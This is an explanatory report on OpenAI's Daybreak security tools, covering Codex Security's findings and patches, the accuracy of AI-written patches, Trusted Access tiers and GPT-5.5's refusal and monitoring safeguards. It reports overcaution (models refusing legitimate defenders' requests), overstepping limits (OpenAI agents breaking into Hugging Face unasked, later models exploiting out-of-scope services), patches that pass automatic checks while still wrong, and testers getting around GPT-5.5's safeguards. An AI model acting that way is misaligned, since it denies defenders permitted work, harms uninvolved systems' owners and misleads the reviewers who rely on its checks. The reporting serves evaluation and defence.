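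### OpenAI's beta figures

OpenAI published its main figures on Codex Security when it opened the research preview in March 2026. In the month they covered, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. It reported about one critical finding for every 1,500 commits, and one critical or high-severity finding for every 106.

OpenAI presented the rarity of critical findings as a sign that the tool keeps noise low. It does suggest that reviewers got few urgent alerts, but a tool that raises few alerts can still be wrong about most of them. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 11,353 findings the agent had validated or how many the users had accepted as real.

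The company also reported three improvements during the beta:

| What improved | Reported change | What OpenAI left out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in repeated scans of the same repository | Down 84% "in one case" | The typical change, and what counted as noise |
| False-positive rate, across all repositories | Down more than 50% | The rate before and after |
| Rate of findings with exaggerated severity | Down more than 90% | The rate before and after |

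The second row gives no starting rate, so it could describe very different tools. The share of wrong reports might have fallen from 80% to 39%, which would still waste a lot of a maintainer's time, or from 10% to 4%, which would be excellent.

The term "false-positive rate" is also ambiguous. Security companies often use it for the share of reports that turn out to be wrong. In statistics, it is the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags. The difference is large when nearly everything tested is harmless. If the tool wrongly flagged only 0.5% of 1.2 million mostly harmless commits, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms, more than half the number of critical and high-severity findings in the beta. OpenAI's phrase, "false positive rates on detections," suggests the first meaning but doesn't settle it.

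In October 2025, OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test repositories. This figure measures recall, the share of existing flaws that a tool finds. It doesn't account for false reports, so a tool could score 100% by flagging every line. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, and known flaws may have appeared in the model's training data.

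By then, outsiders had confirmed some of the tool's findings. OpenAI had used it on open-source projects and counted 14 CVE numbers from the results, two of them for flaws that others had also reported. Several were memory errors in GnuTLS, a library that encrypts network connections. Others were more like the invoice flaw, including a way around two-factor login in GOGS, a program for hosting code, and a case in which changing a password didn't replace the user's session. These findings are good evidence that the tool can find both types of flaw in code it didn't write. They don't establish its error rate, because OpenAI chose which reports to send and didn't say how many the maintainers rejected.

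### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

The closest figure to an absolute one came in November 2026 from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's own institutions. They reviewed 27 software projects using several advanced models, including OpenAI models obtained through Daybreak, and tools that included the Codex Security plugin. According to OpenAI's account of their joint report, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84, as genuine.

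This is stronger evidence than the beta figures in one important respect, because the software's maintainers judged the issues. They knew how the software was supposed to behave, and they had little reason to be generous to an AI company because they would have had to fix whatever they accepted.

The 95% covers all the models together, and OpenAI gave no separate result for its own models or for the plugin, so it isn't the accuracy of Codex Security. It also describes only the issues that maintainers assessed, at the end of a process that OpenAI credits to both AI and human expertise. If the agencies' staff had already thrown out the weak reports, the models' raw output could have been much less accurate. OpenAI didn't say how many suspected issues the models originally produced. A "genuine" issue also isn't necessarily exploitable, since a maintainer can agree that a check is missing on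 a page that no attacker could open.

ENISA had already used an OpenAI model to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and one of them resembles the invoice flaw. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities, didn't check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link. An attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account repeatedly. The flaw, CVE-2026-73431, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. As with the invoice flaw, nothing crashes, and a tester has to know that a recovery link should work only once.

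Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, did its checking outside a container, on real systems. Its researchers used OpenAI models to help identify six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. They directed the search themselves, tested each hypothesis and verified what an attacker could do with the flaws. CERT Polska had already observed attacks that MikroTik's fixes later stopped, so there was little doubt that outsiders could reach the software.

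## How a patch is written, and what counts as fixed

After trying to reproduce a flaw, Codex Security proposes a patch if it can write one. OpenAI describes the proposal as a minimal diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes, with the file name and a little of the surrounding code. For the invoice page, it might look like this:

```
  invoice = find_invoice(number)
+ check_owner(invoice)
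  show(invoice)
```

The plus sign marks the new line. The address and payment card pages already call `check_owner`, which allows access only to the customer who owns the record. A maintainer can read such a small change in seconds, and it is less likely than a large one to affect unrelated code.

With this patch, `check_owner` would also block staff, who are allowed to view all invoices. The two-account test wouldn't catch the mistake because both accounts belong to customers. A reviewer might notice it, and a test in which an employee opens invoice 1042 would catch it.

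### From a diff to a pull request

In June 2026, OpenAI said that Codex Security would "develop a targeted patch, and verify the result." The company has published less about how the tool checks patches than about how it checks flaws. Its FAQ answer on avoiding broken patches describes only how the tool ranks and reproduces suspected flaws, steps that come before any patch exists. A team that wants more assurance can repeat the attack on a patched copy, run the project's existing tests and add new ones for cases such as the employee's.

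Codex Security proposes a patch but doesn't apply it. A user reads the diff next to the finding and can push it to GitHub as a pull request, where the maintainers can discuss the change and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. The plugin can also write patches in bulk for a backlog of findings, and people choose which ones to apply. The backlog can include findings from other scanners or from bug-bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports.

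The plugin can then export its findings to a company's vulnerability tracker or save them as a SARIF file, a standard format for passing results between security tools. Someone eventually changes an entry's status to "fixed."

### Five meanings of "fixed"

Suppose the maintainers have corrected the patch so that staff can still see invoices. The patch changes only the billing program's first page, but the original programmer also forgot the ownership check on a second page, where customers download invoices as PDFs.

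| State | What has happened | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patch written | A diff exists | Every installed copy still shows strangers' invoices |
| Proof of concept no longer works | The two-account attack fails on a patched copy | The same attack succeeds on the PDF page |
| Patch accepted | The maintainers have merged the change | Firms are still running the old version |
| Patch deployed | A firm has installed the new version | Its invoice page is safe, but its PDF page isn't |
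| Deployed fix checked | Someone has tested the firm's own server | The PDF page, unless the tester tried it |

A firm could reach the last row and still leak every invoice if its tester only repeated the original attack. Verified remediation requires testing for the underlying mistake, which here means trying every page that returns an invoice.

The states don't always come in this order. Maintainers can merge a patch without running the proof of concept. A company that runs its own website may deploy a change minutes after accepting it, but the firms that installed the billing program may take months.

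Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, use the term "fake fix" for a patch that passes the visible tests without removing the root cause. They try to catch such patches with hidden "ghost tests", which try other versions of the attack. A ghost test for the billing program might request invoice 1042 as a PDF. In their pilot study, eight PhD students repaired flawed Python code, sometimes by hand and sometimes with help from GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model. The students produced two fake fixes in 16 attempts by hand and none in 16 attempts with the model. These numbers are too small to show that the model helped, but they do show that people write fake fixes too.

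Professional maintainers have also published incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists cases in PyYAML, Pillow and Django, three widely used Python packages, where a first fix left part of the problem in place and the rest received its own CVE number. In PyYAML, the remaining flaw let attackers run their own code.

### What Codex Security's totals measure

OpenAI published its largest totals on 22 June 2026. Since the March preview, the cloud service had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the company said over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed." It didn't say whether the 500,000 included the 70,000.

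A person who marks a finding as fixed has at least judged it to be fixed. She may have merged a patch or tested the company's live server, though some people probably mark a finding as soon as they have written the change. The 70,000 figure therefore mixes several of the five states, but most of it is probably accepted patches, since the tool works on repositories.

The automatic total is harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't explain the method. The service might scan the code again and close any finding that no longer appears. This would correctly close the invoice finding after the maintainers merged the ownership check, but it would also close the finding if someone had deleted the page for other reasons or if the model missed the flaw the second time. Because the service scans a repository and not the servers that run the code, we probably can't learn much about deployment from either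 total.

The severity of these findings is also unknown. During the earlier beta, the tool reported one critical or high-severity finding for every 106 commits. At that rate, 30 million commits would yield about 280,000 such findings. OpenAI's total of fixed findings is much higher, so many were probably less serious, unless the tool had begun to report serious flaws far more often.

### Patches for open-source projects

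Patch the Planet, the open-source program OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, counts issues, patches and accepted patches separately, which makes its results easier to follow. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. The engineers then use the models to look for flaws, reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before reporting anything. They also write and test patches, but the maintainers decide what goes into the project.

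OpenAI had posted its first detailed totals by August 2026, and its Daybreak page still showed them in early October. Trail of Bits gave much higher ones in early November:

| | OpenAI, by August | Trail of Bits, early November |
|---|---|---|
| Codebases under review | 41 | 72 |
| Issues | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 (31% of issues) | 679 (33% of issues) |
| Patches accepted upstream | 143 (17% of issues, 54% of patches) | 472 (23% of issues, 70% of patches) |

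"Upstream" means in the original project, not in the products built on it. The last row measures the third state, patch accepted. OpenAI says the engineers test patches before maintainers review them, so the second-to-last row may cover both of the first two states. The issues row measures none of the five states, and neither organization counts how many users have installed the fixes.

The November figures do not mean that 23% of the flaws had been fixed, because some issues are not real flaws and some accepted patches do not fix exactly one flaw. OpenAI defines its issues as findings "surfaced for validation," and Trail of Bits includes reports that people closed while sorting them. On its dashboard, the issues awaiting a patch, the open patches and the accepted patches add up exactly to the total. Some reports listed as awaiting a patch will therefore never need one, unless Trail of Bits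 leaves the closed reports out of these groups and the sum is a coincidence.

In the program's first week, the number of merged pull requests was also an unreliable count of the vulnerabilities fixed. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 37, and 51 public issues, of which the projects had closed 19 with a fix. Some of the merged pull requests added tests, security scanning or features that the maintainers had long wanted, so they didn't necessarily repair a vulnerability. Some fixes also didn't come from Trail of Bits. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, received a private report of several flaws and wrote all eight fixes themselves within hours. The public totals also left out most of the issues that engineers had reported privately.

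Whether an issue has been patched also depends on how long ago it was reported. By November, an issue that an engineer reported in the program's first week, in June, had had months to be patched, while the newest issues had had only days, and the program was still adding projects. Measuring how well the program works would require following all the confirmed flaws from one month for, say, half a year. Neither organization has published such figures.

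Even so, the two columns suggest that work is piling up before patches are written. Maintainers accepted 70% of patches, up from 54%, so they don't seem to be turning down most of what they receive. But the number of issues without a patch grew from 595 to 1,376. Trail of Bits wrote after the first week that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that the hard work was confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept.

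Trail of Bits also published comments from maintainers. One wrote that the findings were all correct and came with patches that needed only "minor tweaks." Another said the project now had hundreds of usable bug reports, many with proposed fixes. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, and OpenAI pays for the work, but the comments still help show what maintainers value, since several contrast these reports with the AI-generated ones they usually get.

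### RouterOS: checking the fix against real attacks

The work on MikroTik's routers by Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, went further than most of these projects, because someone checked the released fix against attacks that were already happening. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) reports that the team used GPT-5.5-Cyber and the later GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could combine two of the six flaws to take over a router without logging in, if its SSH service, which administrators use for remote control, was reachable from the internet. CERT Polska later identified the pair as CVE-2026-67279 and CVE-2026-86060. The second let an attacker gain full administrative rights with a specially written username.

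The researchers built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, where the agent created and restored machines, compared software versions and wrote test scripts. The researchers repeated each successful test on a machine in a clean state and ran negative controls, tests in which the attack should fail, to avoid mistaking an unrelated effect for success. CERT Polska says that the models greatly sped up the analysis, but that preparing the laboratory and verifying the results were still among the most laborious parts of the project.

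Attackers had been breaking into MikroTik routers since at least 2 September 2026. MikroTik released patched versions a day later, according to eSecurityPlanet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH*, and CERT Polska reported confirmation that they stopped the attacks it had observed. This is a better check than repeating a researcher's proof of concept on a test copy, because it involved the software customers install and the methods criminals used. It isn't evidence of how well AI writes patches, since the fixes came from MikroTik.

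Each router's owner still had to install the update. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) reports that on 5 September the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices reachable over SSH. The scan didn't check how many were vulnerable.

Installing the update wasn't always enough either, because an attacker who had already broken in might have created an account that still worked after the flaw was fixed. MikroTik therefore made the new version check the router's settings for known signs of tampering when it starts, disable the suspicious entries it recognizes, and mark the device as "Flagged." CERT Polska warned that a router without this mark may still be compromised, and told administrators to look for unknown users and scripts.

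### How often AI-written patches are wrong

Before Daybreak, the largest test of automatic patching was the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

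Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined how reliable such patches are. They gave two existing agents, Claude Code and the simpler MultiRetrieval, the 63 flaws and an input that triggered each one. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still built, the input no longer triggered the flaw and the project's own tests succeeded. Experts then read the patches that had passed and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

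Some of these patches hid a symptom. An agent might limit the number of rounds in an endless loop without correcting the reason it never ended. Others fixed only the path that the test input had taken. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, which the project's tests didn't cover. Another removed a command that released memory, so the program gradually used more of it.

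The two highest-scoring teams in the competition, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, did better, with about 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several inputs that triggered the bug, fuzz the program again after patching it, or use a model to critique the result. For the billing program, the first method would mean trying the PDF page as well as the invoice page. Zhang and several of the other researchers belong to Team Atlanta, but the competition results came from the organizers' database.

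Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes how members of the team repeated the experiment with newer models early that year. They tried ten combinations of models and harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, and read all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. But even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. The most common error among the 145 wrong patches was a change in the program's normal behavior, like the one that locked staff out of the invoices. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

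They also found a partial remedy. When several agents had each written a patch for the same flaw, another agent compared the patches and picked one. This usually did at least as well as the best single agent, and choosing from three patches worked about as well as choosing from ten.

These experiments probably overstate how well agents do on difficult real-world flaws. The organizers designed the competition to cover many kinds of software and didn't make most of the flaws especially hard. They also gave each agent an input that triggered the flaw. By contrast, the password-manager company 1Password chose six recent, complex flaws in software including Linux and Chrome. eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reports that it tested GPT-5.5, the main model in Daybreak at launch, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

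1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that when models received a mixture of correct and incorrect information, only 26% of their patches removed the flaw without causing other damage. Another 20% removed it but changed how the application worked, according to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*. The remaining 54% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The company also judged more than a third of the clean fixes to be fragile, so only about 17% of all patches were both clean and not judged fragile. CyberScoop quotes the company's researchers as writing that the models "often addressed only a subset of vulnerable code paths," as happened with the billing program's two pages.

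flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) disputes these figures, pointing out that, by the company's own account, its automatic grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but missed defects would make the patches look better than they were, so the objection doesn't suggest that the true success rate was higher. The test also covered only six flaws, so one or two unusually hard ones could have lowered the average a great deal.

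*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports a similar success rate, 24.8% of about 319 patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.83 for preserving what the program did but only 0.25 for removing the flaw. About a tenth of them kept the program working normally but left it insecure. A maintainer who merged one of these would see nothing wrong in daily use, whereas users would quickly report a patch that broke a feature.

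High scores on published flaws also call for caution because models may have memorized the fixes. Vaughan (2026), in *PatchBench*, discusses a benchmark by Shen and colleagues in which about one in four successful repairs reproduced a patch that developers had already written. A model that relies on memorized patches may do worse on flaws that nobody has fixed before, the kind Daybreak's customers most need to repair. Patches that stopped the proof of concept also often failed further tests of security and behavior.

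None of this research measured Codex Security as a complete product, and OpenAI hasn't published the share of its patches that are correct. The success rates in the studies vary too much with the flaws, the models and the information supplied to give a single estimate for Codex Security. But the studies all found that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. In the experiments on the competition's flaws, this happened roughly one time in five or more, even with the best general-purpose agents.

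### Who answers for a patch that breaks something

Suppose the maintainers had merged the first version of the invoice patch, and a firm had installed it and found that its billing staff couldn't open any customer's invoice. The firm would probably complain to the maintainers. If they are volunteers, they may feel responsible but owe the firm nothing, because open-source licenses usually disclaim any warranty. The firm also chose to install the update, perhaps in a hurry because the old version leaked invoices.

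OpenAI's design requires a person to approve a change, and TechTarget's *For CISOs, dawn of OpenAI Daybreak brings good and bad news* concludes that organizations will need people to oversee and take responsibility for what such systems decide. Requiring approval does not ensure that the reviewer has had time to understand the change. Eric Parizo of the research firm Cernivera Research told TechTarget that companies still test, deploy and verify patches largely by hand, and he expects many more patches to arrive. If reviewers approve patches faster to keep up, they will be taking responsibility for code they have barely read.

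Patch the Planet reduces this problem by having experienced engineers write and check the patches before the maintainers see them. Trail of Bits has also published a plugin that checks patches for side effects. A company using Codex Security on its own code has to supply that expertise itself or hire someone who has it.

It would help reviewers to know how often such patches go wrong after they're accepted. Google has used AI agents to write, criticize and test patches for its Chrome browser, with a developer reviewing the result, and fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases. AppSec Santa (2026) noted that Google didn't say how many of the changes it later reversed. OpenAI didn't give that number for its 500,000 fixed findings either. A company can keep its own count by recording, from the first merge, which changes came from the tool and which of those it reversed.

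## Who may use which version of GPT-5.5

At Daybreak's launch, GPT-5.5 had three access levels, and the upper two required approval under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's vetting scheme. A user's level determined whether the model would, for example, attack a copy of a program to help its maintainer test a patch.

### The three levels at launch

| Level | What OpenAI allowed | Who could get it | What OpenAI checked |
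|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | General office work and programming, with standard safeguards | Any customer | No special vetting |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, ranking vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and testing patches | Approved individuals and organizations | Identity, intended use and other signs of trustworthiness |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming and controlled tests of exploits | In a limited preview, defenders responsible for critical infrastructure | The same, with stronger verification and extra controls on the account |

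Red teaming means imitating a real attacker's campaign to see how well an organization defends itself.

A maintainer of the billing program could expect default GPT-5.5 to read the invoice page and suggest adding the missing ownership check. With Trusted Access, it should also write a proof of concept for her to run on her own copy. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber for someone a firm had hired to try the attack on its live server.

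In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI names two further activities that it reserved for approved defenders: using agents to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, and writing exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI said its safeguards would still block these defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

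Customers with Trusted Access didn't automatically get GPT-5.5-Cyber and couldn't secure it by signing a contract, according to OpenAI's June help article *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April, OpenAI had written that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and had promised objective criteria such as identity checks. By June, its criteria also included an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." OpenAI has to judge that ability, and will tend to favor a security vendor with thousands of customers over a hospital that protects only its own network. This may be sensible while access is scarce, because a vendor can share its findings, but it departs considerably from the April promise.

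### Refusals by the model and blocks by a monitor

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorized or destructive acts. If the model does not refuse, a separate monitoring system may still stop the exchange. According to the OpenAI system card, this system works in two stages. First, a classifier, a fast model that sorts text into categories, decides whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies the type of threat, if any, that the response falls under and blocks the response when the risk is too high.

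Customers can often tell whether the model refused a request or the monitoring system stepped in. A model that refuses usually writes a reply and may offer safer help. When the monitoring system steps in, the customer may instead see a warning or an error code, or learn that a different model has taken over the request.

Trusted Access mainly makes the monitoring less strict and leaves GPT-5.5 itself unchanged. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less. A defender may therefore need only the middle level if the monitor keeps blocking their requests, but may need the top one if the model itself refuses them.

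### Two requests about a React flaw

OpenAI published two comparisons to show how the levels differ. Both concern CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React that its maintainers disclosed in December 2025.

In the first comparison, the user asks for a proof of concept with instructions. Default GPT-5.5 doesn't supply one. In OpenAI's example, either the monitoring system flags the chat or the model declines and suggests alternatives, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the proof of concept and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

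The second user asks the model to run the exploit on a live target and gives its web address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to check whether the user's own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber doesn't refuse. It prepares an attack on the address and reports success against a local test server, though the example doesn't show it breaking into the live system.

OpenAI presents both requests as authorized work, but neither includes evidence of permission, and the second user doesn't say who owns the address. Each request is worded the same way at both access levels, so only the customer's level can explain the different answers.

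The line between the two upper levels makes sense, since a proof of concept run on one's own test server harms nobody, while an attack on a live server requires its owner's consent. But it can't fully stop a dishonest user at the middle level from attacking other people's servers, because once he has a working proof of concept, he can run it without using the model.

### Why stating one's permission doesn't help

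*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models could be more likely to refuse a request when users explained that they had permission. The researchers, from the AI company Scale AI, examined how three models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, replied to 2,390 requests. The requests came from a US competition in which students defended live systems against professional attackers.

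The models refused 12.2% of these requests, although every one came from a legitimate defender. They refused most often when students wanted to make a system harder to attack (43.8%) or analyze malware (34.3%). The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned that they were authorized, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the other requests. When the researchers removed these mentions, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%.

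Only about 6% of the requests contained such a mention, so this result rests on a small part of the data. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic answers as refusals. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the percentages don't describe GPT-5.5, but the explanation the researchers suggest still matters. Attackers also claim to be security researchers, and a model may learn to treat the claim as a trick. A developer who wants to give real defenders more freedom therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation.

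### What a verified identity can't establish

The outside evidence OpenAI uses is mostly about the user's identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the company Persona checks individuals' government IDs and runs other identity checks, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device. Organizations apply through a form that asks about their business and planned work, and the person submitting it verifies their own identity. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber* is the Malay version of this form.

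OpenAI allows even approved customers to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. It makes customers responsible for staying within that limit.

Suppose one of the firms that run the billing program hires a consultant to test its server. OpenAI has checked her passport, and her company has approved access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Last year she tested the same program for another firm, under a contract that has since ended. She copies that firm's server address from her notes by mistake and asks the model to try the attack.

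She passes all the identity checks because she is a real security professional using her own account, but the test is still unauthorized. OpenAI's definition of abuse includes dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization," but the model is given only an address, as in the second React example. Even if she uploaded her current contract, the model could not verify that the document was genuine or that the firm had the right to permit the test.

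OpenAI therefore relies heavily on attestation, a formal statement by the customer. The customer warrants that its application is accurate, promises to report changes, and accepts responsibility for everything its staff do with the approved accounts. If a breach of the terms leads to a claim by a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI can also end its access without a refund. These terms give the consultant's employer good reason to keep its list of targets accurate, but most of the penalties can apply only after a mistake has been made.

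Monitoring might catch a customer who attacked hundreds of unrelated addresses. One old address among many legitimate tests would look like another client.

A technical check would have stopped this mistake. Website owners often prove that they control an address by publishing a code there, and a testing service could demand such a code before it attacked anything. OpenAI's application terms don't require one. Requiring a code would add work to each engagement, and a firm that wanted to surprise its own technicians might have trouble publishing it without alerting them. A firm that controls an address may also still lack permission to test it, for example if it rents its server from a hosting company that forbids such tests.

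OpenAI's rules also left it unclear whether consultants could test their clients' systems. In June, OpenAI restricted access to "approved internal workflows only," but in the same article it allowed customers to test other people's systems with explicit permission. In August, it expanded a partner program that expressly covers work for clients, who receive the results but no direct access to the models (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

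Permission is much less of a problem when the work involves only source code. Anyone can download the open-source billing program and look for flaws in their own copy without entering anyone else's system. OpenAI's outside advisers recommended that much of this research remain generally available, as long as it produces defensive results such as tested patches. They thought some more advanced work was too sensitive for general access but should be open to verified defenders.

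### Protecting and watching approved accounts

Vetting the consultant would achieve little if a thief could take over her account with a stolen password. From 1 June 2026, individuals using OpenAI's most capable and permissive cyber models had to turn on phishing-resistant login, which prevents a fake login page from capturing anything a thief could reuse. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system had such protection. In September, OpenAI began requiring a physical security key for individual accounts and gave existing users until 1 October to comply. As Biometric Update explains, the ID check connects a real person to an account, and the key protects that account at later logins. Neither check restricts what the rightful owner does after logging in.

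In a help article updated in November, OpenAI apologized for a technical problem in its ID verification process. It had withdrawn access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The company didn't say how many accounts were affected or whether it had approved anyone who should have failed.

OpenAI monitors what customers do over time after they log in. If an account crosses a risk threshold, automated systems examine it more closely, and in some cases a person does too. Depending on what they find, OpenAI can tighten the blocking, suggest that the user apply for Trusted Access, or suspend the account. An account's history can reveal more than a single request does. A user who asks about a published flaw may be a defender, but probably isn't if they then try to exploit it on a series of strangers' servers.

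This monitoring works less well when OpenAI can't see the requests. Some customers use its models through another company's platform, and some have a Zero Data Retention arrangement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models in such cases, because it may know less about the user, the environment or the purpose. Customers with the strictest privacy rules, which may include hospitals and banks, could therefore find it harder to get the most permissive models.

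Approved customers must also limit access to staff who need it, and they may not resell it or build it into a product for outsiders without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI concedes in the application form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

### Safeguards that failed

According to OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final ones worked. OpenAI reports that other outside testers' confirmed high-severity attacks all failed against the launch version. That is reassuring about the methods those testers tried, but the institute had found a weakness that OpenAI's preparations missed.

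OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during an internal test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its deployment safeguards for the test, but it hadn't asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Customer vetting couldn't have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

The incident suggests that even if the consultant enters the right address, an agent might go to the wrong server on its own. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in later tests by OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber, avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 94.49% of the time, so it failed in about one test in 18. The later GPT-6 Cyber avoided doing so in 99.93% of tests, and in every test when OpenAI added its deployment instructions.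 OpenAI ran these tests itself, and an agent on a real network may leave the approved scope in situations they don't cover.

For that reason, OpenAI advises customers not to rely on the model's restraint alone. In August it recommended running security work in isolated environments, cut off from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and using permission settings to enforce the scope of a test. It also urged Codex users to turn on automatic review, a separate check of risky actions before the agent carries them out. An isolated environment would suit a maintainer testing her own copy of the billing program. The consultant, who must reach a live server, would depend more on correctly configured permissions.

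### Approved defenders who still met refusals

Many defenders complained that they, too, were being stopped by the safeguards OpenAI designed to keep attackers out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many had met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers kept running into refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

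OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber and renaming the access levels. Daybreak Blue took the place of GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and Daybreak Red took the place of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The underlying scheme was still called Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared the models on an internal set of advanced requests, which included developing exploit chains and getting around login checks:

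| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

The researchers' complaint was well founded, because even a defender who had passed OpenAI's strictest vetting could still expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse more than 40% of requests of this kind.

The first two rows show that customers gain little on such requests when OpenAI removes only the outer safeguards. Daybreak Blue switched off the system-level guardrails for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refused nearly all of them. Blue can still be useful, because OpenAI chose requests well beyond ordinary code review or patch testing. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for everyday work, which is what most defenders need.

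A higher completion rate also isn't necessarily an improvement, because OpenAI measured how often the models carried out requests, and some requests should be refused. In one example, a user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and reads login data stored by the browser. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A red team might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a credential thief could use it too, and the request doesn't mention a client. By training the model to comply, OpenAI chose to rely more on vetting its customers.

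### The levels by late November 2026

The middle level, Daybreak Blue, remained restrictive after August. In a test of remote attacks that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Cyber, the general model GPT-6 Astra refused every task when used through Blue. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers say Blue's limits leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Such attackers don't face these refusals, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how capable the open models are compared with OpenAI's, and on whether the researchers' work requires live attacks.

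Access to newer models also became more complicated. By late November, OpenAI applied reduced refusals under Blue to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two of the first GPT-6 models. Customers needed Red for its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and both Red and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI left reduced refusals off by default, so even approved customers had to turn them on.

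Only organizations could apply for Red, although OpenAI had made exceptions for some individuals. An independent researcher who had verified her identity and bought a security key could therefore apply for Blue at most. By then, GPT-5.5-Cyber was available only to customers who already had it. OpenAI plans to remove it on 1 February 2027 from its API, the interface through which other software uses its models.

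## What GPT-5.5 could do in security tests

Once a defender has passed OpenAI's vetting and the model no longer refuses the work, the results depend on how capable the model is. When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June 2026, it compared that version with ordinary GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks, sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. University researchers had designed all three. OpenAI reported these scores:

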